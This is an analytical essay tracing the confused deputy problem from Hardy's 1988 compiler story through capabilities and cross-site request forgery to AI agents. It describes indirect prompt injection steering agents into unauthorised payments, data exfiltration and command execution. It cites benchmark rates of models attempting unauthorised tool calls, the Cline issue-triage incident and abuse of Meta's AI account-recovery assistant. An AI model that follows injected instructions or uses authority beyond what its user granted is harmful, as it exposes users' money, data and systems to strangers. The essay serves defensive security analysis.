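# The confused deputy problem and unwitting intermediaries in AI agent deployments

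## The original confused deputy and what defines one

A confused deputy is a program or other agent that is led to use its legitimate authority on behalf of a party that lacks that authority. The name comes from computer security. *The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler that wiped out a company's billing records because a customer had named the billing file as the destination for its output. The customer had no permission to access that file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked only the compiler's permissions.

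The same problem arises with AI agents, which are language models connected to tools such as email, payments or code execution. These agents use other people's permissions, and much of what they read can come from strangers. Two other arrangements are superficially similar because they also involve an intermediary. In one, people carry out tasks for AI systems without knowing the purpose. In the other, AI agents are used to hide who is responsible. An intermediary is a confused deputy only if it meets fairly exact conditions, which are easiest to see in Hardy's case.

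A principal is a person or organisation on whose behalf a program, agent or worker acts. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), defined the principal as the entity that receives authorisations in a computer system, and for that reason "the unit of accountability". Authority is the ability to access a resource, such as by writing a file, sending a message or moving money. A deputy is a program, AI agent or person that holds authority, its own or someone else's, and acts at someone's request. Mail servers, bank clerks and compilers are all deputies, and most of them never cause trouble.

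### The compiler at Tymshare

Tymshare sold timesharing, in which many customers ran programs on the same central machines. Hardy places the events about eleven years before he wrote, around 1977. He calls the story "nearly true" and says he changed inessential details, so it is more a worked example than an incident report.

The compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, was stored in a directory called SYSX. A customer started it with a RUN command and could add the name of a file to receive debugging output. Tymshare's staff had also altered the compiler to collect statistics on which features of the programming language people used. The compiler saved these statistics to (SYSX)STAT, a file in its own directory whose name the programmers had written into its code.

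The compiler needed permission to write to that file, so the staff gave it a "home files license". The operating system let any program with this license write to files in the directory where it was stored, so the compiler could write to every file in SYSX.

SYSX also contained the billing records, in a file named (SYSX)BILL. A user learned the name, ran the compiler, and gave (SYSX)BILL as the file for his debugging output. The compiler asked the operating system to open that file for writing. The operating system checked the compiler's permissions, found the licence, and opened the file. The debugging output replaced the billing records.

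Nothing in this chain malfunctioned. The rule allowed a licensed program to write in its home directory, and a licensed program did so. No rule covered the person who had supplied the file name.

### Two masters

Hardy traces the loss to the compiler running with authority from two sources: the customer, who yielded his own authority to it when he typed RUN, and the licence. In Hardy's phrase, the compiler "serves two masters", and it had a proper use for both authorities. It needed the customer's to write debugging output into his directories, and it used the licence to write the statistics.

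To write either statistics or debugging output, the compiler sent the operating system a file name and asked to open the file. The request could not specify whose authority the compiler meant to use, so the operating system granted it if either source of authority covered the file. As Hardy writes, the compiler "had no way of expressing these intents".

Later writers call this arrangement ambient authority, which is permission that applies to whatever a program names, without the program specifying which permission it is using or for whom. Miller, Yee and Shapiro, in *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003), define it as authority that a program exercises without selecting it. They compare it to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens if the person in front of it is deemed worthy. Ordinary Unix file permissions work this way, since a program asks to open a file without presenting a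 credential, and the request succeeds or fails. They argue that a program that cannot identify the authority it is using cannot connect that authority with a purpose, and so cannot safely use it for anyone else.

### Repairs that did not generalise

The most obvious fix is to have the compiler check the file name before it writes, and Hardy considers several versions of this check. The compiler could refuse any file outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse files in SYSX, but the name SYSX did not exist when the programmers wrote the output code, and someone with proper access to SYSX might want output there. It could refuse (SYSX)BILL specifically, but then someone would have to change the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared in the directory. All these checks rely on the file name, which does not show who supplied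 it or what that person is allowed to do.

Narrowing a confused deputy's permissions limits the damage it can do but does not remove the confusion. The compiler needed to write only one file, (SYSX)STAT, but its licence covered the whole directory. A licence for STAT alone would have saved the billing records, and such narrowing is good practice anyway. However, Hardy adds in a parenthesis that (SYSX)STAT needs protection too. A user who named it as his debugging file would still have destroyed the statistics.

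(Retellings of the story tend to hide this. Miller and his co-authors say in a footnote that they simplify: in their version the compiler has access to BILL because it writes the billing records itself. In Hardy's version nobody ever intended the compiler to touch BILL. The two versions share a fault, which is that the compiler used authority it properly had for a purpose that nobody had given it for.)

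Changing the operating system's rules also caused problems. Each new clause that let programs open files in more situations made formerly secure programs insecure, and each new restriction broke legitimate programs. The last time Hardy wrote out the rule for when a program could open a file, it contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

Tymshare then tried a better fix, a system call that let a program "switch hats", that is, select one of its two authorities before making a request. If the compiler selected the customer's authority before trying to open (SYSX)BILL, the operating system would refuse. This solved the original case, but some applications needed more than two authorities. Permissions also governed things other than files, and those mechanisms needed similar switches. The changes spread through the system, and Hardy found no obvious general form for them.

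He leaves one more candidate as an exercise for the reader, the access list, which is attached to each resource and records who may use it. The list for STAT must include the compiler so that it can write statistics there, but then a user can again name STAT as his debugging file. *ACLs Don't* (2009), a paper from HP Laboratories, gives the general reason. When more than two principals take part in an interaction, access lists cannot yield correct decisions, because information needed for those decisions is lost when one party passes a message to the next. At Tymshare, the lost information was that the customer had supplied the file name.

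### Joining the name to the permission

Hardy's solution was to use capabilities. In computer security, a capability is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and authorises its use, not a measure of what a system can do.

Under this design, the compiler receives a capability to the statistics file once and uses it whenever it writes statistics. A customer who wants debugging output gives the compiler a capability to a file he chooses, and the compiler writes the output through that capability. The customer passes no file name, and the operating system does not look up permissions at the time of writing, because holding the capability is the permission. A customer cannot get the compiler to overwrite the billing records, because he has no capability to BILL and knowing the file's name does not give him one.

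Unix file descriptors are close to this. A program gets a descriptor when it opens a file and can pass it to another program. If the customer had to open the output file himself and pass the descriptor to the compiler, his attempt to open (SYSX)BILL would fail because the system would check his authority rather than the compiler's.

With capabilities, a program cannot designate a resource without also having permission to use it. Hardy had noticed that the old system used one mechanism to tell the compiler which file to write and another to authorise the writing, and he took this as a sign of poor design. Miller and his co-authors turn the observation into a property, "no designation without authority", and argue that no system of access lists can have it. An access list is kept with the resource and lists who may use it. Programs therefore need a separate way to name the resource, and anyone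 can use that name, even without permission to use the resource.

Hardy reports that his colleagues feared capabilities would fill up the machine's storage. He says the systems they built were fast, and smaller than comparable ones with access lists because capabilities replaced many special-purpose mechanisms. By then he was senior architect at Key Logic, whose KeyKOS operating system was built on capabilities, so he had an interest in presenting them favorably. He also warns that systems that only added capabilities to older mechanisms sometimes had the disadvantages of both.

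Removing ambient authority does not by itself make a program safe. Miller and colleagues give the example of someone who tries every key on the ring until one opens a locked door. That person has separate keys but can still be confused, because he has lost track of what each key is for. Their advice amounts to labelling each key with its purpose as soon as it is received.

### The conditions, and some cases to test them on

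The compiler was a confused deputy because of three things together. It had legitimate authority over the file, the request that named the file came from a party without that authority, and the compiler had no way to tie the action to the right source of authority. The check could therefore establish only that the compiler itself was entitled to act.

Logging in with a stolen password is not a confused deputy attack, because the thief presents the credential himself. *HTTP State Management Mechanism* (Barth, 2011), the standard for web cookies, describes a similar case. A cookie is a small piece of data that a website gives to a browser and the browser sends back with later requests, often as proof that the user has logged in. If a webmail user's cookies travel unencrypted, an attacker on the network can intercept them, replay them to the mail server, and read the user's mail. In both cases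 the attacker uses the credential directly, so there is no intermediary with its own authority to confuse.

Suppose a clerk who can issue permits takes a bribe to issue one to an applicant who does not qualify. The clerk is an intermediary with legitimate authority that the applicant lacks, but he knows whose authority he is using and that his employer did not give it to him for this. He is corrupt because he could tie the act to its proper source and chooses not to. If the applicant instead presents a forged letter from the clerk's superior, in an office where no one can check letters, the clerk is a confused deputy. If the office has a telephone and he did not bother to call, the case is less clear, because he had the means to check and did not use them, much as a programmer at Tymshare might have forgotten to switch hats. Miller and his co-authors would probably still count him, since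 they define a confused deputy simply as one that somebody has manipulated into using its authority inappropriately. The stricter condition usefully directs attention to what the deputy's surroundings made possible.

Hardy calls the Trojan horse the "companion problem", and it comes closer to being a confused deputy. A Trojan horse is a program that appears useful but secretly works for its author. When a user runs it, it receives the user's authority, just as the compiler did, and uses that authority for someone who has none over the user's files. But the program is not confused, because its author wrote it to misuse the authority it receives, and a better way to keep two authorities apart would not change its behaviour. (One could correctly say that the author has misled the user, but then the deputy is the user, and the program is the means of deception.) The two problems are companions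 because both arise when a system gives a program all of its user's authority. Passing a program a capability to only one file limits the damage a malicious program can do and also shows a legitimate program which file the user means.

Cross-site request forgery meets all the conditions. A user logs in to her bank, and the bank's server gives her browser a cookie. According to a document by the web standards body W3C, cookies have traditionally followed the ambient authority model, in which the browser attaches a cookie to every request within the cookie's scope. While the login is still valid, she opens a page that an attacker controls, and a script on the page submits a form ordering the bank to make a transfer. The browser attaches the cookie, and the server finds it valid and moves the money. Here the browser is the deputy, the user's login is its authority, and the request comes from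 a page whose author has no access to the account. The browser sends the cookie whether the user or the page initiated the request, so the cookie cannot show which of them did.

*The Confused Deputy rides again!*, from the web-security project Waterken, explicitly compares the browser to Hardy's compiler. The browser acts for the user, with her passwords, and also for the websites whose pages it displays. The most popular defence, according to Waterken, is to put an unguessable secret into the bank's genuine form and have the server reject any request without it. An attacker can still write a form but cannot fill in the secret. The secret is effectively a capability, because the requester must present it to be granted permission. West (2015), in *First-Party-Only Cookies*, proposed reducing the ambient authority instead, by letting a server declare that browsers should send a given cookie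 only with requests from the site's own context. Encryption defeats the interception that Barth describes but does not prevent this attack, because the genuine browser sends the genuine cookie over its own secure connection.

MITRE runs a widely used public catalogue of software weaknesses, and its entry for the confused deputy, *CWE-441*, locates the fault in the same place. The weakness is that a product passes on a request without sufficiently preserving its original source, and so appears to be the source itself. In one hardware example, code with low privileges on a chip cannot read certain protected registers, so it instructs another component, which moves data around in memory, to copy them out. That component issues the request under its own identity and gets the data. The fix is for the component to forward the identity of the code that asked. GCVE's version of the entry, *CWE 441*,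 lists the conditions that make this a vulnerability: the intermediary has a different level of access from the requester, the attacker cannot reach the target directly, and the attacker can make a request that the intermediary is not explicitly intended to forward on the requester's behalf.

MITRE also concedes that one could call the confused deputy a fundamental aspect of most vulnerabilities that require an active attacker. A flawed program generally has permission to do what the attacker makes it do. The worry is fair, because if every break-in through a program is a confused deputy, the term explains nothing. Requiring that the deputy had no way to tie its act to a source of authority excludes corrupt clerks and malicious programs, but it does not sharply separate confused deputies from every kind of software bug. Some of the cases that capabilities fail to stop are borderline in this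 way.

### What capabilities can and cannot guarantee

For a long time, the claim that capabilities prevent confused deputy attacks rested on stories like Hardy's. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016), Rajani, Garg and Rezk gave what they believed was the first formal definition of a program free from such attacks, then tested the claim against it.

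They work in a very small programming language. Each memory location r has an owner, O(r), and the principals stand in an order of authority. Code running for principal P may write to r only if P ≥ O(r). The program has one empty slot, which an attacker may fill with any commands at all, to run with the attacker's own authority. Now take the locations that the attacker would like to change. The program is free from confused deputy attacks if, whatever code the attacker chose, at least one of the following holds for each of those locations r and the value v it contains when the program finishes:

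- The attacker had no control over it. Any other code in the slot would also have left v in r.
- The attacker could have done it alone. Some code running with only the attacker's authority could have put v in r.

There was no attack in the first case, and the attacker did not need a deputy in the second. The definition covers only writing, so it excludes cases where someone tricks a deputy into revealing a secret.

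Rajani and his co-authors then run the language under two regimes. Under access control, the system checks authority when code writes. Under capabilities, it checks earlier, so code cannot obtain a reference for writing to r unless it has the authority to write there. A one-line version of Hardy's compiler, which compiles a source and stores the result wherever the caller says, fails the definition under access control. It satisfies the definition under capabilities because the attacker cannot get the reference he would need to point the compiler at a protected location.

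So far this confirms Hardy, but in three other small programs the deputy already has a reference to the protected location, and the attacker only influences what goes into it. In the first, the attacker writes 42 to a place the deputy reads from, and the deputy copies it into the protected location. The authors suggest that this could model an SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form ends up altering a database. In the second, the deputy writes either 41 or 42 depending on a yes-or-no value that the attacker sets, without copying anything from the attacker. In the third, a reference to the protected location is in memory from the start, and the deputy follows it. Every use of a reference in these programs is legitimate, so the capability regime permits them all.

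| What the attacker supplies | Access control | Capabilities | Tracking copied values | Tracking all influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The location to write to | allows the attack | stops it | stops it | stops it |
| The value the deputy writes | allows the attack | allows it | stops it | stops it |
| A yes-or-no input that decides the value | allows the attack | allows it | allows it | stops it |
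| A value, where memory already holds the reference | allows the attack | allows it | stops it | stops it |

Rajani and colleagues prove that capabilities prevent every confused deputy attack under certain restrictions. Neither the deputy's code nor its initial memory may contain references to the protected locations that interest the attacker. They describe these restrictions as "extremely strong" and say that they leave the language useless for almost all practical purposes. The restrictions have this effect because they remove the authority that made the program a deputy.

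The last two columns of the table cover provenance tracking, the remedy they propose instead. The system labels each value with a lower bound on the authority of everyone who has influenced it, and refuses to write a value with a low label to a high-authority location. The simpler version follows values only as the program copies and computes with them. The full version also keeps a label for the conditions that led the program to its current line, so it catches the yes-or-no case. They prove that this version prevents confused deputy attacks with no restrictions on the program or its memory. However, it has more runtime overhead and halts some programs that no attacker has touched, because low-authority data affected a choice.

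There is a further complication that the formalism cannot settle, and it seems to me the one that matters most outside the toy language.

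## AI agents steered by content they read

Full provenance tracking halts a program when low-authority data influences a high-authority action. That rule would stop an AI agent from doing much of the work people want from it. Someone who asks an agent to handle her email wants other people's messages to affect what it does. If a colleague proposes meeting on Tuesday, the agent should reply about Tuesday, but it should ignore a stranger's message that contains an order to forward her other correspondence. In both cases an outsider's text influences an action that only she can authorise, and a label recording where the text came from does not distinguish them.

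In indirect prompt injection, someone places unwanted instructions in content that an AI agent reads during its work, such as a web page or an email, and the agent follows them. This person doesn't need an account on the system or contact with the user, only a way to put text where the agent will read it.

### Why a model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

A language model takes a sequence of text, called its context, and produces a continuation. To turn the model into an agent, a deployer adds ordinary software that assembles the context, sends it to the model, and checks the output for a request to use a tool. If there is one, the software runs the tool, appends the result to the context, and sends everything back to the model. The context contains the deployer's standing instructions, the user's request, and any web pages, emails and files the agent has opened so far.

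Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write one step of this loop as

aₜ ~ f(· | p, Trₜ₋₁, Mₜ)

The model f draws its next action aₜ from a probability distribution that depends on the user's prompt p, the record Trₜ₋₁ of earlier actions and their results, and memory Mₜ, which includes the standing instructions. A stranger's email enters through Trₜ₋₁, and the formula gives p no special status over the other inputs. Hardy's compiler, by contrast, had a fixed program, and a customer could supply only values for it to work on.

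Developers can mark which text in a model's context comes from the user and which from a tool, and they train models to give some sources priority over others. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that such training makes models propose fewer unauthorised actions, so it slightly overstates the problem when it says that the model treats all text in its context as equally authoritative, whatever its origin. But the markers are part of the same sequence as the text they label, and the priority is a tendency that the model learned from examples. Unless the deployer adds a separate check, no other part of the system enforces that priority. An attacker can choose wording unlike the training examples, which may get past it.

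Removing everything phrased as an instruction would not work either, since much of what people give agents to read is instructions. Siu and colleagues compare a recipe that says to bake at 350°F with a malicious text that says to email out all the user's data. Both are commands from an outside source, but a user who asked for help with dinner wants the agent to follow the recipe. Even the same sentence can be harmless or harmful depending on the context, as an order to delete a particular file is routine during a clean-up the owner requested but sabotage when it comes from a web page.

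Judging an action properly requires knowing which pieces of text caused it, where they came from, and whether the action serves the user's objective. Siu and colleagues define functions for these, which they call oracles because they specify what a perfect check would need but not how to compute it. Tracing an action to the text that caused it is an open problem in interpretability, the study of how models work internally, and current methods give only coarse approximations. One could ask the model which instruction it was following, but its answer might be a rationalisation and would also need checking.

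The user may not know that the agent has read anything from outside. Many assistants automatically fetch a preview of a web address mentioned in a conversation and add the page's title and description to the context. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026), a study from eBay, calls the result context flattening, because text from the open web ends up beside the user's instructions with little to show that it deserves less trust. Outside text can also arrive in a tool's description of itself, a message from another agent, or notes the agent saved in an earlier session. Surapani and colleagues cite evidence that false notes in an agent's memory can work better than a direct attack, because the model treats them as established context.

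### From an inbox summary to a payment

Surapani and colleagues illustrate the problem with a hypothetical example. A user authorises an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox and gives it permission to read. The agent is an orchestrator, which breaks a task into parts and can hand them to more specialised agents.

The orchestrator opens the messages, and one of them contains an outsider's request for something beyond a summary, such as forwarding data or making a payment. Anyone who knows the address could have sent it, so the inbox is both a resource the agent has permission to use and a channel through which strangers can reach the agent.

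The orchestrator passes the request to a finance sub-agent, whose job includes payments, but does not tell it that the user authorised only reading. The sub-agent receives what looks like a normal assignment from a normal source. It calls the payment tool with a valid credential, and the payment goes through.

At the end of the chain, the payment service checks the credential and correctly identifies the caller. It cannot detect that an email prompted the payment, or that the user asked for a summary. As at Tymshare, every check produced the correct result for what it tested.

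The decisive step is the handover between the two agents, where the read-only restriction is lost. The HP paper on access lists described this kind of loss in general terms. Here it occurs because the restriction was stated only in an English sentence, and common credentials cannot express it. OAuth, the standard that many services use to let one program act on a user's account, expresses permissions as scopes with names like "email.send". Surapani and colleagues point out that such a scope does not record the task, the permitted recipient, or the chain of people and agents behind the request. They also cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata, in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their environments.

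Surapani and colleagues suggest keeping separate records of who passed authority to whom and where each piece of content came from. In the invoice case, a check at the moment of payment would need both. The record of authority runs from the user through the orchestrator and sub-agent to the payment service, and its only visible fault is that the permission grew along the way. The record of content shows that a stranger's email led to the payment.

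A single agent with access to both the inbox and the payment tool could make the same payment for the same reason. Splitting the work between two agents adds a point at which the restriction can get lost and makes the payment harder to trace.

### How this differs from Hardy's compiler

Surapani and colleagues name three differences between the agent and the operating-system case. One is that the agent's decision is probabilistic and depends on the wording of its prompt. Hardy's compiler would have overwritten the billing file every time a customer named it, but an agent may ignore an injected instruction once and follow it the next time, so a test in which nothing happens is weak evidence that it is safe. If an injected email works 3% of the time and attempts are independent, an attacker who sends fifty has about a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. Surapani and colleagues therefore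 consider a failure rate of a few per cent acceptable for text quality but not for irreversible actions.

The authority is also spread over more parties. At Tymshare, a single operating system kept the records of both the compiler's authorities, which made a fix like hat-switching possible. In the invoice case, the user's wishes are in a chat, the deployer's policy is in a configuration file, the sub-agent holds the credential, and the payment service has its own rules. Different organisations may control these, and none of them is well placed to compare what the others know.

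Finally, the attacker's request arrives as content inside a document, email or tool response, whereas Hardy's customer entered the billing file's name in the field for file names. This difference is less sharp than the other two, because cross-site request forgery also starts from content that the user chose to open. In that attack, however, the order reaches the bank as a structured request with known fields, which the bank can check. An order to an agent can appear anywhere in an email, so there is no particular field for a filter to check.

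### The dispute over what counts

Researchers agree that the invoice payment is a security failure, but disagree on whether to call it a confused deputy attack. Siu and colleagues use the term strictly. They represent permissions as a set R of pairs, where (x, y) ∈ R means that x may access y. An action that accesses some target is a confused deputy attack when

(s_user, s_target) ∉ R and (s_agent, s_target) ∈ R

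Here s_user is the authenticated user who started the task. In words, the user is not allowed to access the target but the agent is, and the agent accesses it while working for that user.

In their example, an employee asks an agent to show her all employee salaries. She has no access to the human resources database, but the agent does because it also performs administrative tasks. If the agent runs the query, it uses its own permissions when it should use hers. This is close to the formal definition by Rajani and colleagues, in which an attack requires that the attacker could not have achieved the result alone.

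In the same framework, indirect prompt injection is a separate category, in which an instruction from an unauthenticated source leads to an action that does not serve the user's objective. In another category, capability misuse, an agent takes an action that it has permission for but that the task does not call for. For example, a cooking assistant might look up the user's medical records when she asked only for recipes. Nobody requested the lookup, so there is no outside party for the agent to be confused about.

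Other authors use the term more broadly. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) describe an attacker who uses injected content to manipulate an agent into using its legitimate authority for the attacker's goal. (Both work for VotalAI, which sells a product for controlling agents.) Lan and colleagues likewise call it a confused deputy problem when web content leads an agent to misuse its network access. They say the ambiguity has shifted from which principal the deputy is serving, in traditional cases, to what the principal intended.

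| Case | Strict: the user lacks permission and the agent has it | Broad: injected content leads the agent to misuse its authority |
|---|---|---|
| An employee asks for everyone's salaries | Yes | No |
| An email leads to a payment, and the user may make payments | No | Yes |
| An email leads to a payment, and the user may not make payments | By the formula yes, by the verbal description no | Yes |
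| A customer gives Hardy's compiler the name of the billing file | Yes | No |

The strict definition handles the salary query well, but whether it covers the invoice case depends on the user's own permissions, which seem irrelevant. If the user is a finance manager who is allowed to make payments, the formula does not apply, because she could have reached the payment service herself. If she is an assistant who is not allowed to make payments, the formula applies, although the email, the agent's behaviour and the stolen money are the same. Even then it applies for an odd reason, which is that she lacks permission to make a payment she never asked for. In Siu and colleagues' verbal description, the command comes from an authenticated source, but in the invoice case it comes from a stranger.

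The problem is that the formula compares the agent with whoever started the task. If it compared the agent with whoever wrote the instruction, the invoice case would qualify in both versions, because the email's author has no permission to make payments from the company's account. That would also be closer to Hardy, who was concerned with the party for whom the compiler used its authority. However, the strict formula is easier to apply, because a system generally knows which user is logged in and an administrator can look up what that user may access, whereas finding out which text prompted an action requires solving the attribution problem.

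Siu and colleagues also restrict their framework to one agent acting for one authenticated user. They say it does not specify how authorisation should pass from one agent to another, which is the step that fails in the invoice case.

The broad definition has the opposite gap if its reference to injected content is taken literally. It excludes the employee who asks for salaries, because she asks the agent directly instead of hiding instructions in a document, even though the agent answers with authority she lacks. It also excludes Hardy's own customer, who typed the file name into the command himself. Surapani and colleagues avoid this gap by referring more generally to legitimate authority that someone induces to act for an unauthorised party, which includes both the salary query and the email.

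A test based on intention is also hard to apply when the user wants the content to decide what the agent does. Suppose she tells the agent to pay the invoices in her inbox, and it pays a convincing fake sent by a fraudster. The fraudster's text determined the payee and the amount, but the agent was following her instruction, and a human clerk might have made the same mistake. The broad definition could arguably include this case, because she did not intend to pay a fraudster. If it does, the term will cover nearly every fraud against an agent.

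The general condition for a secure action in Siu and colleagues' framework does not resolve this. It requires that the action serve the user's objective, and also that either each source of instructions be authenticated or the action serve the user's objective. Any action that meets the first requirement also meets the second, so the second adds nothing as written. Yet it ought to matter in one of their examples, where a recipe page tells a shopping agent which of the user's payment methods to use. They call this a violation because only the user should make that choice, even though the purchase serves her objective, but the source condition in their formula would allow it.

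Some attacks fit both definitions. Siu and colleagues describe a malicious document that leads an agent to save a note that a user named Alice has temporary administrator rights. When Alice later makes a request, the agent retrieves the note and opens a database that she is not allowed to access. Injected content caused the error, and the agent had a permission that Alice lacked.

It seems best to keep Hardy's idea and treat whoever originated the request as the party without authority. This covers both the salary query and the invoice email. The distinction Siu and colleagues draw still matters for choosing a remedy. Making the agent act with the employee's own permissions would stop the salary query, but it would not stop the invoice payment if the user is a finance manager.

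### How often models attempt unauthorised actions

Models follow injected instructions often enough for this to matter. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) summarises results for 27 models from a companion benchmark. Each trial gives a model with tools an injected request. The model fails if it issues an unauthorised call or outputs evidence that the harness can match exactly, such as a planted secret. The average failure rate was 0.603 for 12 cheaper models and 0.189 for 15 flagship models.

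These rates count attempts in a sandbox, where the calls could not move money or send anything out. In a real deployment, the damage would depend on how the model's tool calls were checked and how often attackers got the model to read their text. The figures come from one independent researcher, who uses them to support a control he designed. He gives no confidence interval for the difference between the groups and notes that both contain high outliers. He also infers that companies run high-volume agents on the cheaper models because of their price, but does not claim to have measured which models they use.

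Individual results vary widely around the averages. In the cheaper group, gpt-4o-mini and glm-4.5-air attempted the unauthorised action in every trial. Some of the gap between the groups evidently goes with the models' size or cost, because two Google models of the same generation differed sharply, with a rate of 0.980 for gemini-3.1-flash-lite and 0.000 for gemini-3.1-pro-preview. One pair cannot show how much of the gap this explains, and the models' age may also contribute, since OpenAI released gpt-4o-mini in 2024.

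The wording of the attack mattered at least as much for some models. Mellafe Zuvic compares a crude injected instruction with one that presents the same dangerous action as a necessary step in the user's task. The rate rose from 0.000 to 0.571 for gemma-3-12b-it, from 0.027 to 0.459 for mistral-large, and from 0.283 to 1.000 for glm-4.7. Testing Gemma with only the crude version would have suggested that it was immune. The low rates among the flagships call for similar caution, because they cover only the attacks in this benchmark, and a different attack might succeed more often.

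A model can also have a low rate because it fails to operate the payment tool. Latam-GPT, a model for Latin America, attempted the task-related attack in 52% of trials in English and 4% in Spanish. Mellafe Zuvic says the lower rate may reflect real robustness in Spanish. However, he ran a compressed version of the model that had to write its tool calls as plain text, and it may have been worse at producing valid calls in Spanish.

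Lan and colleagues measured something closer to completed harm, but in a narrower setting. They asked an agent to "summarize this page" and put adversarial instructions in the page's content or metadata. An attack succeeded if the agent sent a request to a server the researchers controlled. Over 480 runs, about 89% of attacks succeeded. In 95% of those successes, a safety check on the agent's final answer found nothing wrong, because the agent had sent out the data in an earlier step and then returned a harmless summary that gave the user no reason for suspicion.

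The setup favoured the attacker in some ways. The model, qwen2.5:7b, was small enough to run locally, the secret was in plain view in its context, and the standing instructions covered little beyond the format for using tools. But the researchers deliberately used simple and explicit attacks. The 89% is therefore a poor guide to how often a large commercial agent would fail. The experiment does show that a test that examines only an agent's answers can miss nearly all the successful attacks.

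### Cline's issue-sorting agent

Cline is an AI coding assistant with public source code. On 21 December 2025, its staff added an agent, running on Anthropic's Claude, to sort the bug reports and requests that people post as issues on the code-hosting site GitHub. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), the company's own account, shows that the central mistake was letting an agent that could run commands on its host machine read issues that any GitHub user could open. A user could therefore get the agent to run code of their choosing by writing instructions in an issue's title.

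The issue-sorting agent's permissions let it read Cline's source code but not change it, and write only to issues. But its workflow shared a store of temporary files with the nightly workflow that published new versions of Cline. Someone who could run code through the agent could plant files in that store, and the nightly workflow, which had access to the publishing credentials, would load them. Both the agent and the publishing workflow could therefore act as confused deputies. The agent would run a stranger's commands because an issue contained them. The publishing workflow would run the planted files, without any mistake by a language model, because they were where the workflow normally loaded its own files from.

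The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January 2026. Cline did not address his report until he disclosed the flaw publicly on 9 February, and then removed the vulnerable workflows within half an hour. Khan wrote in *Clinejection* that the flaw had allowed anyone with a GitHub account to compromise Cline's releases and publish malware to millions of developers.

Cline began replacing its credentials the same day. For npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages, the staff deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. They checked a management page, saw no active tokens listed, and assumed the job was done. On 17 February a third party used the exposed token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool. That version was available for about eight hours. It differed from the previous release only in its version number and an added step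 that installed another program, OpenClaw, which Rizwan describes as legitimate.

The attack did much less harm than Khan had warned it could. Rizwan reports that Cline compared its releases with their source code and found no other unauthorised version, and that nobody delivered malicious code to users. He explains how an attacker could have reached the credentials, but does not say who took the token or what text steered the agent. The case is therefore good evidence that a company deployed such an agent and that someone misused a credential exposed through the flaw, but weaker evidence about the exact steps in between. The flaw was open for 50 days, 39 of them after Khan's report. An ordinary error in replacing a token then allowed the unauthorised release.

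The case also makes it hard to separate a user's request from injected content, because the person who opened an issue both set the agent's task and supplied the material it had to process. That person was logged in to GitHub but unknown to Cline. Rizwan concludes that letting a language model run commands while it processes untrusted input is functionally equivalent to letting every GitHub user run them.

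### Meta's account recovery assistant

A deputy can also misuse its authority in response to a direct request. Krebs on Security (2026) described a video that pro-Iranian hackers released showing how to take over an Instagram account through Meta's AI support assistant. The attacker started a password reset, opened a chat with the assistant, and told it to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address, which let the attacker reset the password. Hackers briefly defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force.

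In *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general, Meta acknowledges that unauthorised third parties exploited a vulnerability in an "AI-assisted account recovery system". Meta discovered it on 31 May, but the company's filing in Maine dates the start of the breach to 17 April, according to Gizmodo's *Meta Says Thousands of Instagram Accounts Were Breached*. The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* give the number of people affected as 20,225. SecurityWeek reports that Meta counted accounts that lacked two-factor authentication, had a password reset through the tool and were likely accessed by hackers. The figure may be too high, since some of the people who accessed those accounts may have been the legitimate owners, according to the same report.

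The attacker asked the system directly for what he wanted, and the system had the authority to do it, so nobody had to hide instructions in a web page or an email. The case does not literally fit either definition. It involved no injected content in the sense that Dantuluri and Sundi describe. The attacker was also not the authenticated user that the formula by Siu and colleagues requires, since password recovery exists for people who cannot log in. But the case closely resembles Hardy's compiler, because someone with no right to the account named it, and the recovery system used its own authority to change it.

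It is less clear that the language model failed. SecurityWeek reports that Meta said the assistant worked properly and blamed a bug in separate code, which did not check the email address. If so, the assistant passed on the kind of request it was meant to handle, and conventional software failed to verify that the requester owned the account. The confused deputy would then be the recovery system as a whole. A more cautious model might have helped, but it would not have fixed the bug. The hackers said the method failed on accounts with multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password.

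## Limiting what a steered agent can do

Meta blamed its breach on a missing check in ordinary code. A deployer can write such a check without knowing how to make a language model resist manipulation. This matters for responsibility as well as security, because a deployer who cannot stop strangers from misleading the model may still be able to stop the resulting payment or disclosure.

### Choosing tools and checking calls

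A deployer can limit an agent when choosing its tools, and again each time the agent uses one. An agent without a payment tool cannot pay anyone. But an agent that handles refunds needs a refund tool, and choosing which tools it has doesn't control who it refunds or how much. To control that, the deployer needs per-call authorisation, a check outside the model on whether the deployer permits a particular action with its specific values, such as the recipient and amount.

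Mellafe Zuvic calls the choice of tools "capability gating", although a tool list is not a capability in Hardy's sense. He also distinguishes per-call authorisation from the format checks that most agent software already performs. A format check can require an account number to be text, but an attacker's account number would pass that check.

In June 2026 he audited fixed versions of the public source code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. None had a default check that compares the actual values in a model's tool request with a policy before the tool acts, and refuses the call if they fail.

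LangChain and LlamaIndex look up the tool the model names and run it with the values the model supplies. In LangChain, a developer can attach functions that observe each call, but their return value does not stop it. If the model requests a tool that does not exist, LlamaIndex sends it an error message instead of raising a security alert. Stripe's toolkit provides useful coarse limits through a list of allowed actions and a key with restricted permissions. Within those limits, it passes on whatever amount, customer and payment the model supplied.

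Mellafe Zuvic read code but attacked no live service, and he does not claim to have found a vulnerability. Stripe's remote servers may make further checks that he could not inspect. By default, all three toolkits leave the check to whoever builds the application. Some builders have presumably added one, and the audit does not show how many deployed agents lack it.

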